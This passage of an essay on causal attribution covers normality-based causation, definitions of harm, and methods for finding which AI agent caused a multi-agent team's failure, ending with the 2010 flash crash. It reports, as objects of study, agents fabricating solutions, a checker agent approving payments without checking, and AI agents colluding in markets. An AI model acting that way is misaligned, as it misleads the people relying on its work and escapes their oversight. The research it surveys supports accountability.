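3. Count an event as a cause only if the imagined world that shows the outcome's dependence on it is at least as normal as the actual world.
4. If there are several causes, rank them by how normal their imagined worlds are.

To show that either of the two simultaneous throws was a cause, we imagine that neither child throws. That world is more normal than the actual one, so both throws count as causes. To show that the antidote was a cause, we imagine poison in the coffee and no antidote. That world is more normal in lacking the antidote but less normal in containing poison, so we cannot rank it against the actual one, and the antidote is not a cause. The assassin's decision not to use the poison is then not a cause of survival either, which Halpern and Hitchcock do not find especially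 counterintuitive.

The case of the two bodyguards is harder. The actual world has two unusual features, the poison and the antidote, while the imagined world has only the poison. If we simply count unusual features, the imagined world looks more normal, so the antidote still counts as a cause. To avoid this result, we must also treat it as abnormal for the second bodyguard to add poison before the antidote is in.

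The ranking also explains why people call a lit match the cause of a fire and ignore the oxygen, since a world without oxygen is far stranger than one without the match. People are more inclined to call an act a cause when it breaks a rule, and the ranking explains this too. In one story, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist, who then has none left to take a message. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that each person caused the problem. When only assistants were allowed to take pens, the professor's average rating was 4.05 and the assistant's 2.51. When both were allowed to, the ratings were 3.0 and 3.53. On this theory, forbidding professors to take pens makes a world in which the professor takes no pen more normal, and so makes her act a better candidate for the cause.

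In the case of the flowers, each philosophical position corresponds to a different ranking of the world in which the neighbour waters them.

| Position on the neighbour's failure to water | Rank of the world in which she waters |
|---|---|
| Never a cause | Less normal than the actual world |
| A cause of a secondary kind | Normal enough to count, but less normal than a world with cool weather |
| As much a cause as the weather | About as normal as a world with cool weather |
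| A cause only if she was supposed to water | Normal enough to count only if she had a duty or people expected her to |

One objection is that causation should be objective. If causes depend on norms, people with different values can disagree about what caused a death even when they agree about everything that happened. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective but that we should not expect actual causation to be. People judge actual causes after the event, largely to decide who was responsible or what to correct, so norms can reasonably affect their judgments.

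This is a good description of how people use the word "cause", but if breaking a rule makes someone more of a cause, and being a cause makes them more to blame, then anyone who uses the verdict to assign blame counts the same breach twice. An investigator can avoid this by finding the causes from the equations alone and considering the rules only when assessing blame.

Norms based on what usually happens can also favour agents who regularly behave badly. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood raised the case of a neighbour who had been asked to water the flowers but was known to be unreliable. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would see her as less of a cause, though she may be no less to blame. Similarly, a payment agent that approved nearly everything would make its own approvals look normal.

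The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue that normality is unnecessary because better models solve the same problems. For example, adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralises poison removes the antidote from the causes without any ranking by normality. Halpern agrees that this is arguably the better solution in that case, but notes that nobody has proved extra variables can always replace normality. An extra variable is preferable when it describes a real mechanism, because an investigator can check whether that mechanism operated.

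### What counts as harm

Methods for attributing a harm usually assume that one occurred. Yet the philosopher Ben Bradley concluded that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to define it instead, partly because the EU's proposed AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

Their definition uses a *default* level of welfare. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than the default, and some alternative act would have led to a better outcome. In one example, Bob's self-driving car approaches a stationary car on a motorway. Bob would need ten seconds to take control, but the collision is eight seconds away. His car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have.

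If the car's only alternative was to carry on, it did not harm Bob. Bob claims that if it had alerted him, he could have swerved round the obstacle unhurt. If that is true and the default is to be unhurt, the car did harm him. But if the default is the best outcome a reasonably designed car could have achieved, and that outcome includes a minor injury, the car may not have harmed him.

In a second example, an automated system misses an operable brain tumour and the patient dies, although the system is more accurate overall than human doctors. The family compares this with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. The supplier of the payment agents could argue the same way if the agents caught more fraud than the clerks they replaced. Beckers and colleagues treat both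 positions as choices of default and do not say which is right.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default *action* instead of a default level of welfare. The harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, or zero if they would not have been:

harm = expected value of max(0, welfare under the default action − actual welfare)

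We calculate the expected value using everything we know about what happened. Suppose half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The table compares each with no treatment.

| | Patients who survive | Survive but would have died untreated | Die but would have lived untreated |
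|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, although both save the same number of people. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Software that only maximises survival scores the two treatments equally, so the researchers propose subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from its objective.

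These figures also depend on the default. If treatment 2 is already standard and becomes the default action, treatment 1 is no longer harmless. Treatment 1 fails to save 20 per cent of patients. If the two treatments' effects are independent, treatment 2 would have saved 80 per cent of those patients, so treatment 1's expected harm is 0.16.

The two accounts also handle pre-emption differently. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that cannot tell a refugee camp from the camp of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. It bombs one camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. The rebels would have killed the refugees anyway, so the drone did no harm if we simply compare the outcome with what would have happened had it not bombed. Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause, which lets them hold fixed that the rebels did not attack and conclude that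 the drone harmed the refugees. Richens and colleagues offer a more complicated measure for cases where the path to the outcome matters.

The simple comparison also implies that no single agent harmed the firm after the 5–0 vote. The 2015 definition lets us say that three approvals together harmed it. But then every dispute about whether part of a cause is itself a cause becomes a dispute about who did harm.

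### How hard it is to compute an answer

Even when everyone accepts a model, working out what it implies can take too long, because each extra variable doubles the number of sets of variables that a contingency could hold fixed or change. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, determine how hard the problem is in the worst case. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is as hard as any problem in that class.

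| Question | Version of the definition | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Is this event a cause, if all variables are yes-or-no? | 2001 | NP-complete |
| Is this event a cause, in any model? | 2001 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Is this single event a cause? | 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Is this event or group of events a cause? | 2005 | D₂ᴾ-complete |

Checking a proposed answer is quick for an NP problem but may be slow for a Σ₂ᴾ problem. The 2005 definition requires a contingency that works, and the outcome must still happen for *every* way of making only some of that contingency's changes. D₂ᴾ also includes showing that no smaller group of events would do.

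Under the 2005 version, computing the degree of blame for a single event is complete for a class written FP with Σ₂ᴾ as a superscript and two vertical bars as a subscript. This class contains the calculations a fast program could do by sending one batch of Σ₂ᴾ questions to a helper that answers them all instantly. Computing blame requires a batch because blame is the average degree of responsibility over every situation the agent considered possible.

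Finding causes is easier under the 2015 version, and *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) describes the problem as NP-complete. We can check a proposed contingency for a single event by recomputing the model once, but for a group of events we must also rule out every smaller group within it as a cause.

These are worst cases, and an approximate search can often do much better. Reyd and colleagues' basic method changes a few variables at a time and keeps only the most promising combinations at each stage. Their faster method also uses the arrows of the causal model, looking for causes first among the variables that directly affect the outcome and then working backwards.

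They tested it on a model of attackers trying to obtain a computer's master key. With ten attackers and more than a hundred variables, the faster method found every cause in about 1.2 seconds on average. Earlier practical methods generally looked for only one cause and required yes-or-no variables and complete equations. The new methods can also handle variables with more than two values and models that involve chance, but someone must supply a rule for judging which combinations are promising.

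The faster method can miss causes when the model leaves out arrows. Reyd and colleagues also ran an exact version of it on 300 small random models. With the correct arrows, it found the full set of causes in every model. That fell to 40 per cent of models when they removed up to one incoming arrow per variable, and to 14 per cent when they removed up to two. Adding false arrows did not affect the results, though one extra arrow per variable typically raised the number of calculations by about 80 per cent. An investigator who is unsure whether one agent could influence another should therefore include the arrow.

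### The case for using a contested model

Halpern and Hitchcock concede that their method cannot determine which model is right. They defend it because it lets people describe exactly how their models differ, which should lead to better-informed choices. For example, a lawyer who claimed that a defendant caused a harm would have to defend the assumptions about what was normal, and the other side could challenge them one by one.

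This is better than arguing about the word "cause" because it separates the disputes that evidence can settle from the rest. The firm can test whether agent 4 would have approved the payment if agent 3 had rejected it, and whether copies of a model make the same mistakes. Testing can't settle whether the firm should compare its losses with what it would have lost using human clerks or with no loss at all.

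But someone can state an assumption openly and still have chosen it for the verdict it gives. A developer could present an explicit model that lists its software as a single agent because this favours the developer. As a safeguard, investigators can calculate the result under every model that either side can reasonably defend. If agent 2's developer owes between $18,000 and $22,500 in all of them, the choice of model hardly matters. If the range runs from nothing to $45,000, the parties need to argue about which model to use before they discuss the amount owed.

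## Can software find which agent made an AI team fail?

A team of AI agents that searches the web or writes software leaves a log of dozens of messages, and a mistake near the start may show only in the final answer. *Failure attribution* means finding which agent and which step in the log made the team fail. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three hired experts each needed about 31 minutes for a long log. Because the work is so slow for people, developers would like a language model to do it instead.

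The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, tests how well this works. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 agent systems, and human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. Software assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which average about nine steps. The other 58 logs come from teams that people designed, and are much longer. Its creators tried three ways of questioning a judge:

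- *All at once*: the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step*: the judge reads one more step at a time and stops when it thinks it has reached the decisive error.
- *Binary search*: the judge narrows the log down by halves until one step is left.

The best scores at the time were 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step. The agent is easier to identify because a team has only a few agents, and each may take many steps.

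Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports these scores on the same benchmark.

| Judge | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
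| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The differences between these models mean little, because the test sets were probably small. Zheng and colleagues don't give their size, but every score is consistent with 63 short logs and 28 long ones. If so, the best judge found the step in 11 of the 28 long logs (39.3 per cent), and the next best found it in 10. With so few logs, the best judge's true rate could be anywhere between about 24 and 58 per cent. The improvement since 2025 is still too large to be luck. Stronger models have appeared since this test.

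### Two definitions of the decisive step

A score is only as meaningful as the answer it is marked against. Who&When defines a *decisive error* formally. For a run τ, let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ(i, t) be the run we get by replacing agent i's mistaken action at step t with a correct one and letting the later steps change too. The pair (i, t) is a decisive error if

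Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0.

If several pairs qualify, the benchmark picks the one with the smallest t. This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use another definition for their benchmark of 220 failures, called TraceElephant. Their decisive step is the first one after which failure is inevitable:

t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t fails.

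The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*. That agent can differ between the two definitions, as in this log of a payment that goes to the wrong account.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader | Copies the wrong account number from a supplier's invoice |
| 2 | Drafter | Prepares a payment to that account |
| 3 | Checker | Has the job of comparing the number with the supplier register, but approves the payment without looking |
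| 4 | Sender | Sends the money |

Correcting either step 1 or step 3 would have saved the payment. Step 1 came earlier, so the reader is responsible under Who&When's definition. Under the other definition, the checker is responsible because the team could still recover until the checker, its last safeguard, failed at step 3. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which one agent makes up a fact and a verifier fails to notice.

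A developer could reasonably want either answer. Repairing the reader prevents this kind of mistake, while repairing the checker also catches mistakes by other agents. But someone who used the second definition to assign blame would blame the reader for a misreading if the team had no checker, and not for the same misreading if the team had a careless one. Baier and colleagues' strategic responsibility similarly tended to fall on whoever had the last chance to prevent the harm.

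The formula's result also depends on what counts as "feasible". Language models choose their words partly at random, so the sender might have queried the account number at step 4. If that counts as a feasible continuation, failure became inevitable only when the money left, and the formula selects the sender. Chen and colleagues select the checker by asking whose job it was to catch the error. Their answer therefore depends on how the team's designers assigned the roles, which isn't part of the formula.

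Under Who&When's definition, an overdetermined failure may have no decisive error. Suppose the reader copies the wrong account number and the drafter separately enters the wrong amount. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves a wrong payment, so neither is decisive, just as no single approval in the 5–0 vote passed the but-for test. For such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

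The inevitability definition is hard to apply to failures to act. If the team was supposed to pay an invoice and never did, it could still have paid at any time until it stopped. This problem arises in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which uses tests that grade an agent by the final state of a database. The paper places the failure at the first change to the database after which the correct result can no longer be reached. An omission has no such change, so the paper labels the point where the agent gave up.

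### Are the labels or the judges at fault?

In and colleagues think the low scores come mainly from marking judges against a single answer. For their own benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently read 289 logs and flagged every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the flagged steps, 16.2 per cent were flagged by all three experts, 27.8 per cent by two and 56.1 per cent by only one. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, one expert expects the team to search the web first, while another accepts writing code first, so they place the first wrong move at different steps.

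They then ran each judge three times and compared two rankings of the steps in each log, one by how many experts had flagged each step and the other by how many of the judge's runs had. They scored the match with a standard measure of agreement between rankings, which gives more weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect match. On short logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. On long logs, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking.

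This shows that judges notice much of what experts notice, but not that single-answer labels explain the low scores, because the experts had a different task. Two people can disagree about which minor slips to flag and still agree about which mistake was decisive. When Chen and colleagues asked annotators to name one decisive step, the annotators' agreement before discussion was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the responsible agent was 0.72. Both are far from perfect, so some of the judges' "errors" must be defensible answers. *DoVer* (2025) adds direct evidence from Who&When. Annotators who rechecked some of its labels found 14 cases uncertain, and the paper calls it "intrinsically ambiguous" to blame one step for a whole session. A better test of In and colleagues' explanation would score the same judges on the same logs twice, once against single-answer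 labels and once against labels that allow several answers.

Zheng and colleagues blame the judges instead. They suspected that a model's internal activations may indicate which step went wrong even when its answer does not. To test this, they fed logs to small open models and recorded the activations at the end of each step. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on some of the logs to tell the labelled step from the rest, then used it to pick a step in the others. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the step in 47.6 per cent of short logs, compared with 14.3 per cent for the best of three prompts. On long logs, the figures were 28.6 and 7.1 per cent. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

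They also tried to close the gap with *grafting*, a method that identifies parts of the model that tend to attend to the labelled step and adds the step they select to the parts that write the answer. Grafting raised the same model's step score from 14.3 to 30.2 per cent on short logs, but only from 7.1 to 10.7 per cent on long ones.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples and the prompted model saw none. The probe may have picked up regularities in the labels that have little to do with understanding the failure. The study also probed only models with up to 7 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the much larger models in the same study, found 52.4 per cent of the steps in short logs by answering the question, more than any of the probes did. Nobody has shown that any gap between what a judge encodes and what it outputs persists in large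 models.

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, with the cleanest test of the three. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. They estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of its logs. If the drafter pays the wrong account, for example, we can't tell from its output whether it misread the number or received a wrong one. On TraceElephant, they gave a judge the same runs with and without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. The extra information raised its score for identifying the agent from 54 to 66 per cent, and for identifying the step from 17 to 30 per cent. The runs and labels stayed the same, so the extra information must account for the difference.

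Even so, the judge missed the decisive step in most of the complete logs. In one of the three agent systems, it found 52 per cent of the decisive steps in the last third of the log but only 8 per cent of those in the first third. A bad plan can look sensible until the work based on it fails much later.

### Tracing errors through a graph

One family of methods gives the judge more structure. Wang and colleagues' method, DCFA, works like this:

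1. A language model lists the suspicious steps in the log and gives a reason for each.
2. It draws an arrow from one step to a later one if it thinks the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
3. It uses the resulting graph to guess the decisive error.
4. A second model starts at that step and follows the arrows in both directions, estimating how much each correction would improve the final answer.
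5. The method picks the step that appears to matter most.

Averaged over six language models, DCFA found the step that caused the failure in 44.8 per cent of Who&When's short logs and 20.7 per cent of its long ones. The best earlier method found it in 32.3 and 16.7 per cent. DCFA took about 300 seconds per log, compared with 15 for asking a single question about the whole log.

In step 4, the model estimates the effects of corrections without running them, and its method can favour late steps. To score step t, it corrects every step up to t, leaves the later steps as they were, and estimates the final answer, then subtracts the estimate for step t − 1. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a web-browsing agent returns incomplete information at step 8, a coordinator passes it on at step 9, and an assistant makes up a solution at step 12. As long as the made-up solution stays in the log,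 the final answer will probably be wrong even if steps 8 and 9 are corrected, so step 12 gets most of the credit for the improvement. But with complete information, the assistant might not have made up a solution. Who&When's definition allows for that because it lets later steps change.

### Comparing repeated runs

A second approach uses a technique from software debugging. Chen and colleagues describe FAMAS, a method that reruns a failed task many times and applies *spectrum analysis* to the logs, which means looking for actions that occur more often in failed runs than in successful ones.

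Suppose the payment team repeats its task 20 times and fails in half of them.

| Action | Failed runs with this action | Successful runs with this action |
|---|---|---|
| Reader copies the wrong number | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Checker approves without looking | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Drafter prepares the payment | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The drafter's action is no more common in failed runs than in successful ones, so it is no longer a suspect. The reader's mistake and the checker's carelessness remain suspects, but neither is enough alone to cause a failure. In some successful runs the reader made a mistake and the checker caught it, and in others the checker was careless but the number was right. A judge that reads only one failed log cannot see this pattern.

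The successful runs matter because many apparent faults do no harm. In the research behind MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs", according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. But a difference in frequency is only a correlation. If the checker and the reader both tend to make mistakes on long invoices, the checker will appear to be at fault in runs where its approval made no difference.

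### Training a model to find errors

Developers can also train a model for the task. *AgenTracer* describes a model with 8 billion parameters that did up to 18.18 per cent better on Who&When than much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Training needs far more labelled failures than people can supply, so the researchers generated them automatically by replaying failed runs with a correction and by planting errors in successful ones.

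*Who&When Pro* applies the second method on a large scale. Its pipeline replays the start of a successful run exactly, plants one error and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the errors that turn success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the planted error passes the but-for test by construction, so the correct label is known.

But learning to find planted errors may not help with natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on both. The trained methods learned separately from examples of each benchmark. The table shows how often each method found the exact step.

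| Method | Planted errors (Who&When Pro) | Natural failures (TraceElephant) |
|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute, trained | 88.5% | 27.1% |
| ASCon, trained | 77.1% | 18.8% |
| StepFinder, trained | 73.3% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no special training | 62.3% | 23.9% |
| Random choice | 31.1% | 8.7% |

Part of the drop arises because the natural failures have about 27 steps to choose from on average, compared with about 6 in the runs with planted errors. The natural failures also provide far fewer training examples. The comparison with Qwen is therefore more informative. RecordRoute leads Qwen by 26 points on planted errors but by only 3 points on natural failures, or about seven logs out of 218.

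Trained tracers also appear to detect signs that an error was planted. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words in the logs, RecordRoute still found 86.8 per cent of planted errors. They present this as evidence that RecordRoute doesn't depend on the topic, but it also suggests that planted steps have a recognisable form. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identifies such a cue in one part of Who&When Pro, where the labels match the point at which an agent's reasoning stops. Small judges trained on that part scored 99.7 to 100 per cent, beating GPT-4.1 by 41 points. When the researchers added more reasoning after that point, the judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points.

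A firm would also need the tracer to work on its own system. Duan and colleagues trained RecordRoute on some agent frameworks and tested it on others. It found the step responsible for the failure in 49.0 per cent of all the logs, while always choosing the last step would have scored 49.4 per cent. When each framework counted equally, RecordRoute's score rose to 55.0 per cent.

### Does correcting the step rescue the run?

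Every method so far blames a particular step for the failure. To test such a diagnosis, we can restore the team to its state just before that step, correct the step and let the agents carry on. This is an intervention, as in a structural-equation model, except that the software supplies the equations. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses this approach to look for steps whose replacement turns failure into success, and *DoVer* tests each diagnosis by intervening. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, letting a judge test its diagnoses by replay raised its step score from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, a gain of about seven logs out of 220.

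If a failed run succeeds after a step is corrected, that doesn't prove the step caused the failure. Language models behave partly at random, so the run may succeed the second time without any correction. *MASIF* (2026) measures how often this happens. For each of seven set-ups, the researchers took 50 failed runs and 50 successful ones, restored the state at a step that annotators had marked as faulty, and let the team continue with the step either unchanged or corrected. In four set-ups, correcting the step rescued substantially more failed runs than merely continuing. In another, where agents solved mathematics problems, merely continuing rescued 42.1 per cent of the failures, and the correction brought no clear further benefit.

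Without comparing corrected replays with unchanged ones, an investigator might have credited the correction with every success. The useful figure is the difference between the two success rates. If corrected replays succeed in 45 of 100 cases and unchanged replays in 42, the correction appears to explain at most a few of the successes, and perhaps none.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, but the researchers used a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, to generate new runs when they had too few. This weakens the comparison, because a step written by a stronger model could help the team even if the original step had nothing wrong with it. Researchers could rule this out by having the stronger model rewrite a step that nobody suspects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that REFLECT, an attribution method, includes a similar control that applies the repair to the wrong step.

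Replay also cannot settle which of the two definitions of a decisive step to use, because in the payment log, correcting either the reader or the checker sends the money to the right place. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark that scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it works, accepts that the best place to intervene need not be the earliest cause. This distinction matters to a firm deciding whose developer should pay, though it may not matter to a developer who wants a working system.

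Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should also measure whether a replay reproduces the original run before relying on it. They tested this with a simple scripted policy, so that no language model could introduce variation. They saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points, made several copies of each, and compared how each copy continued with the original run. The environment's tools failed at random, 5 or 20 per cent of the time.

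| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that disagreed with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Copies that disagreed with the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, after also saving the position in the random-number sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved files were identical, but they left out how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. The replays therefore matched one another but differed from the original run, and an investigator who only compared replays with each other would have found nothing wrong. The final grade never changed in this experiment, so the fault may sometimes be harmless. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether it affects agents run by language models.

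Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model that runs on someone else's computers. An investigator can instead rerun the corrected step many times and report how often the team succeeds. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this by resampling a step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts, and it can divide the effect of interacting steps using Shapley values. So far its developer has validated it only on artificial examples with known causes. Repeated runs give the chance of success after a correction, but data alone can't settle what would have happened in the original run.

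Few researchers run the test of restoring a working state in the middle of a run and continuing with the same agent. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures, one model found a single paper that did this and the other found three.

### When the fault is in the team's design

All these methods look for a step that caused the failure, and they will usually find one even when no agent did anything wrong. Suppose the payment team has no checker. A fraudster sends a forged invoice, the reader copies the account number correctly, the drafter prepares the payment, and the sender sends the money to the fraudster. Each agent has done exactly what its instructions require.

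Under Who&When's definition, this case has no decisive error because it contains no mistaken action to replace. An annotator who has to name somebody might choose the reader for not being suspicious. The inevitability definition does worse. If none of the agents would ever check the number, every feasible continuation fails from the beginning, so the smallest t is 1 and the formula selects whichever agent acted first.

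A causal model can represent the real fault if it has a variable for whether the team includes a check. Adding a check would have stopped the payment, so the missing check is a but-for cause. Whoever designed the team is then responsible, much as the chair was responsible for the conference paper that had no assigned reviewer.

MAST suggests that such cases are common. Its compilers derived 14 types of failure from 150 logs, and the collection has since grown to more than 1,600 logs. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the main lesson is that poor system design and coordination breakdowns do as much harm as individual models' errors. The paper also cites a study of 10,000 runs in which a badly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

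The labels in MAST come from reading finished logs, so they have the same weakness as any other judge's opinion. Its compilers got stronger evidence by changing the design of some teams and measuring the results. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, these changes brought improvements of 9.4 and 15.6 per cent. The improvements show that the original designs were responsible for some failures, but don't identify which ones.

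A design fault can be hard to distinguish from an agent's fault when one agent organises the others. In TraceElephant, planners and coordinators account for 18 to 29 per cent of the failures, often because they divided the task badly or chose the wrong agent for part of it. The mistake belongs to the planner if it could have assigned the account check but did not, and to the people who wrote the planner's instructions if those instructions fixed the roles in advance.

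Errors can also build up over a series of tasks without any one step being decisive. In a software test that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when each task began with the earlier bugs properly repaired, but only 36.5 per cent when they had to build on their own earlier work. The researchers who ran the test attributed 48 per cent of the later failures to the inherited state of the software. A judge that saw only the last task's log would blame an agent for a problem it had inherited.

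A firm can test the design with the same kind of experiment it would use on a step. It can rerun the task with a better model in place of the suspected agent, and separately with the original model and an added check. If only the better model helps, the agent is the likelier fault. If only the added check helps, replacing the agent would waste money. If each change helps on its own, both the agent and the design pass the but-for test, and there is no single culprit to find.

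## What can be attributed when separately built systems cause harm together?

A developer whose team of AI agents fails can often read the whole log and rerun the task with one step corrected. When the systems belong to different firms, nobody may hold all the records, and nobody can rerun everyone else's software. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect AI agents from many sources to interact more and more, and describe three ways in which they can fail:

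- *Miscoordination*: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- *Conflict*: agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- *Collusion*: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

Collusion, miscoordination and conflict pose different problems for attribution. Two firms' pricing programs can collude only if both take part, so each passes the but-for test. Miscoordination may leave nobody at fault, as when two friends forget to say where they will meet. In a conflict, every agent may have done exactly what its owner wanted. Hammond and colleagues list diffuse accountability as one of the ethical problems, and call for work on who is liable when no single AI system causes a harm.

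A stock market crash in 2010 shows how hard it can be to attribute harm to separately built systems. The trading programs involved were much simpler than today's AI agents, but they too belonged to competing firms and reacted to one another within seconds.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the investigation by staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It focuses on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

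| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 pm | Worries about European debt had pushed prices down. Standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had built up. The E-mini fell about 3 per cent. |
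| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves, trading 27,000 but adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7 per cent. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover. |
| 2:45–3:00 | Many firms stopped trading individual shares. Some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. |

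The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, then partly recovered to close 348 points down. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level.

### The suspects

The staff report focuses mainly on the fund's program, which aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When other traders reacted by trading more, the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

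From 2:32 to 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net, including 35,000 from the program. Investors who wanted to increase theirs bought about 50,000. If we remove the program and change nothing else, sales drop to about 45,000 and no longer exceed purchases, so the program seems to pass the but-for test. The other sellers, as a group, also pass it, because removing their 45,000 sales would also bring sales below purchases.

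Many people blamed high-frequency traders instead. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined the 16 most active high-frequency trading accounts. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and their holdings moved with prices in the same way during the crash as on the three previous days. Slides for the paper presented this as showing that "High Frequency Traders did not cause the Flash Crash." The published paper, however, draws no causal conclusion from how holdings and prices moved together, because each affects the other.

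That caution is right, because someone who behaves as usual can still cause harm when conditions change. The high-frequency traders may even have sped up the fund's sales. They accounted for about a third of the volume between 2:41 and 2:44, and without their trades the target of the fund's selling program would have been a third lower.

Five years later, US prosecutors identified a third possible contributor, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London. He had placed large sell orders that he did not intend to complete. This practice, called *spoofing*, makes other traders think that many people want to sell. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016), and the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* puts his admitted gains at $12.8 million or more.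 A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

Sarao's guilty plea doesn't establish how far his orders moved the price. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tried to estimate this using data from 34 trading days. Adding sell orders for 2,400 contracts, the typical size of Sarao's strategy, lowered the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of one per cent). The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points, which at that rate would have taken about 37,000 such batches of orders.

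Aldrich and colleagues conclude that Sarao's orders were probably not a but-for cause of the crash, and that he could not have foreseen it even if they were. Their estimate of the orders' effect is persuasive for ordinary conditions, but a market close to collapse might react more strongly. They concede that other firms' programs could have been set to detect such orders and helped to drive traders away, and that nobody can disprove this now.

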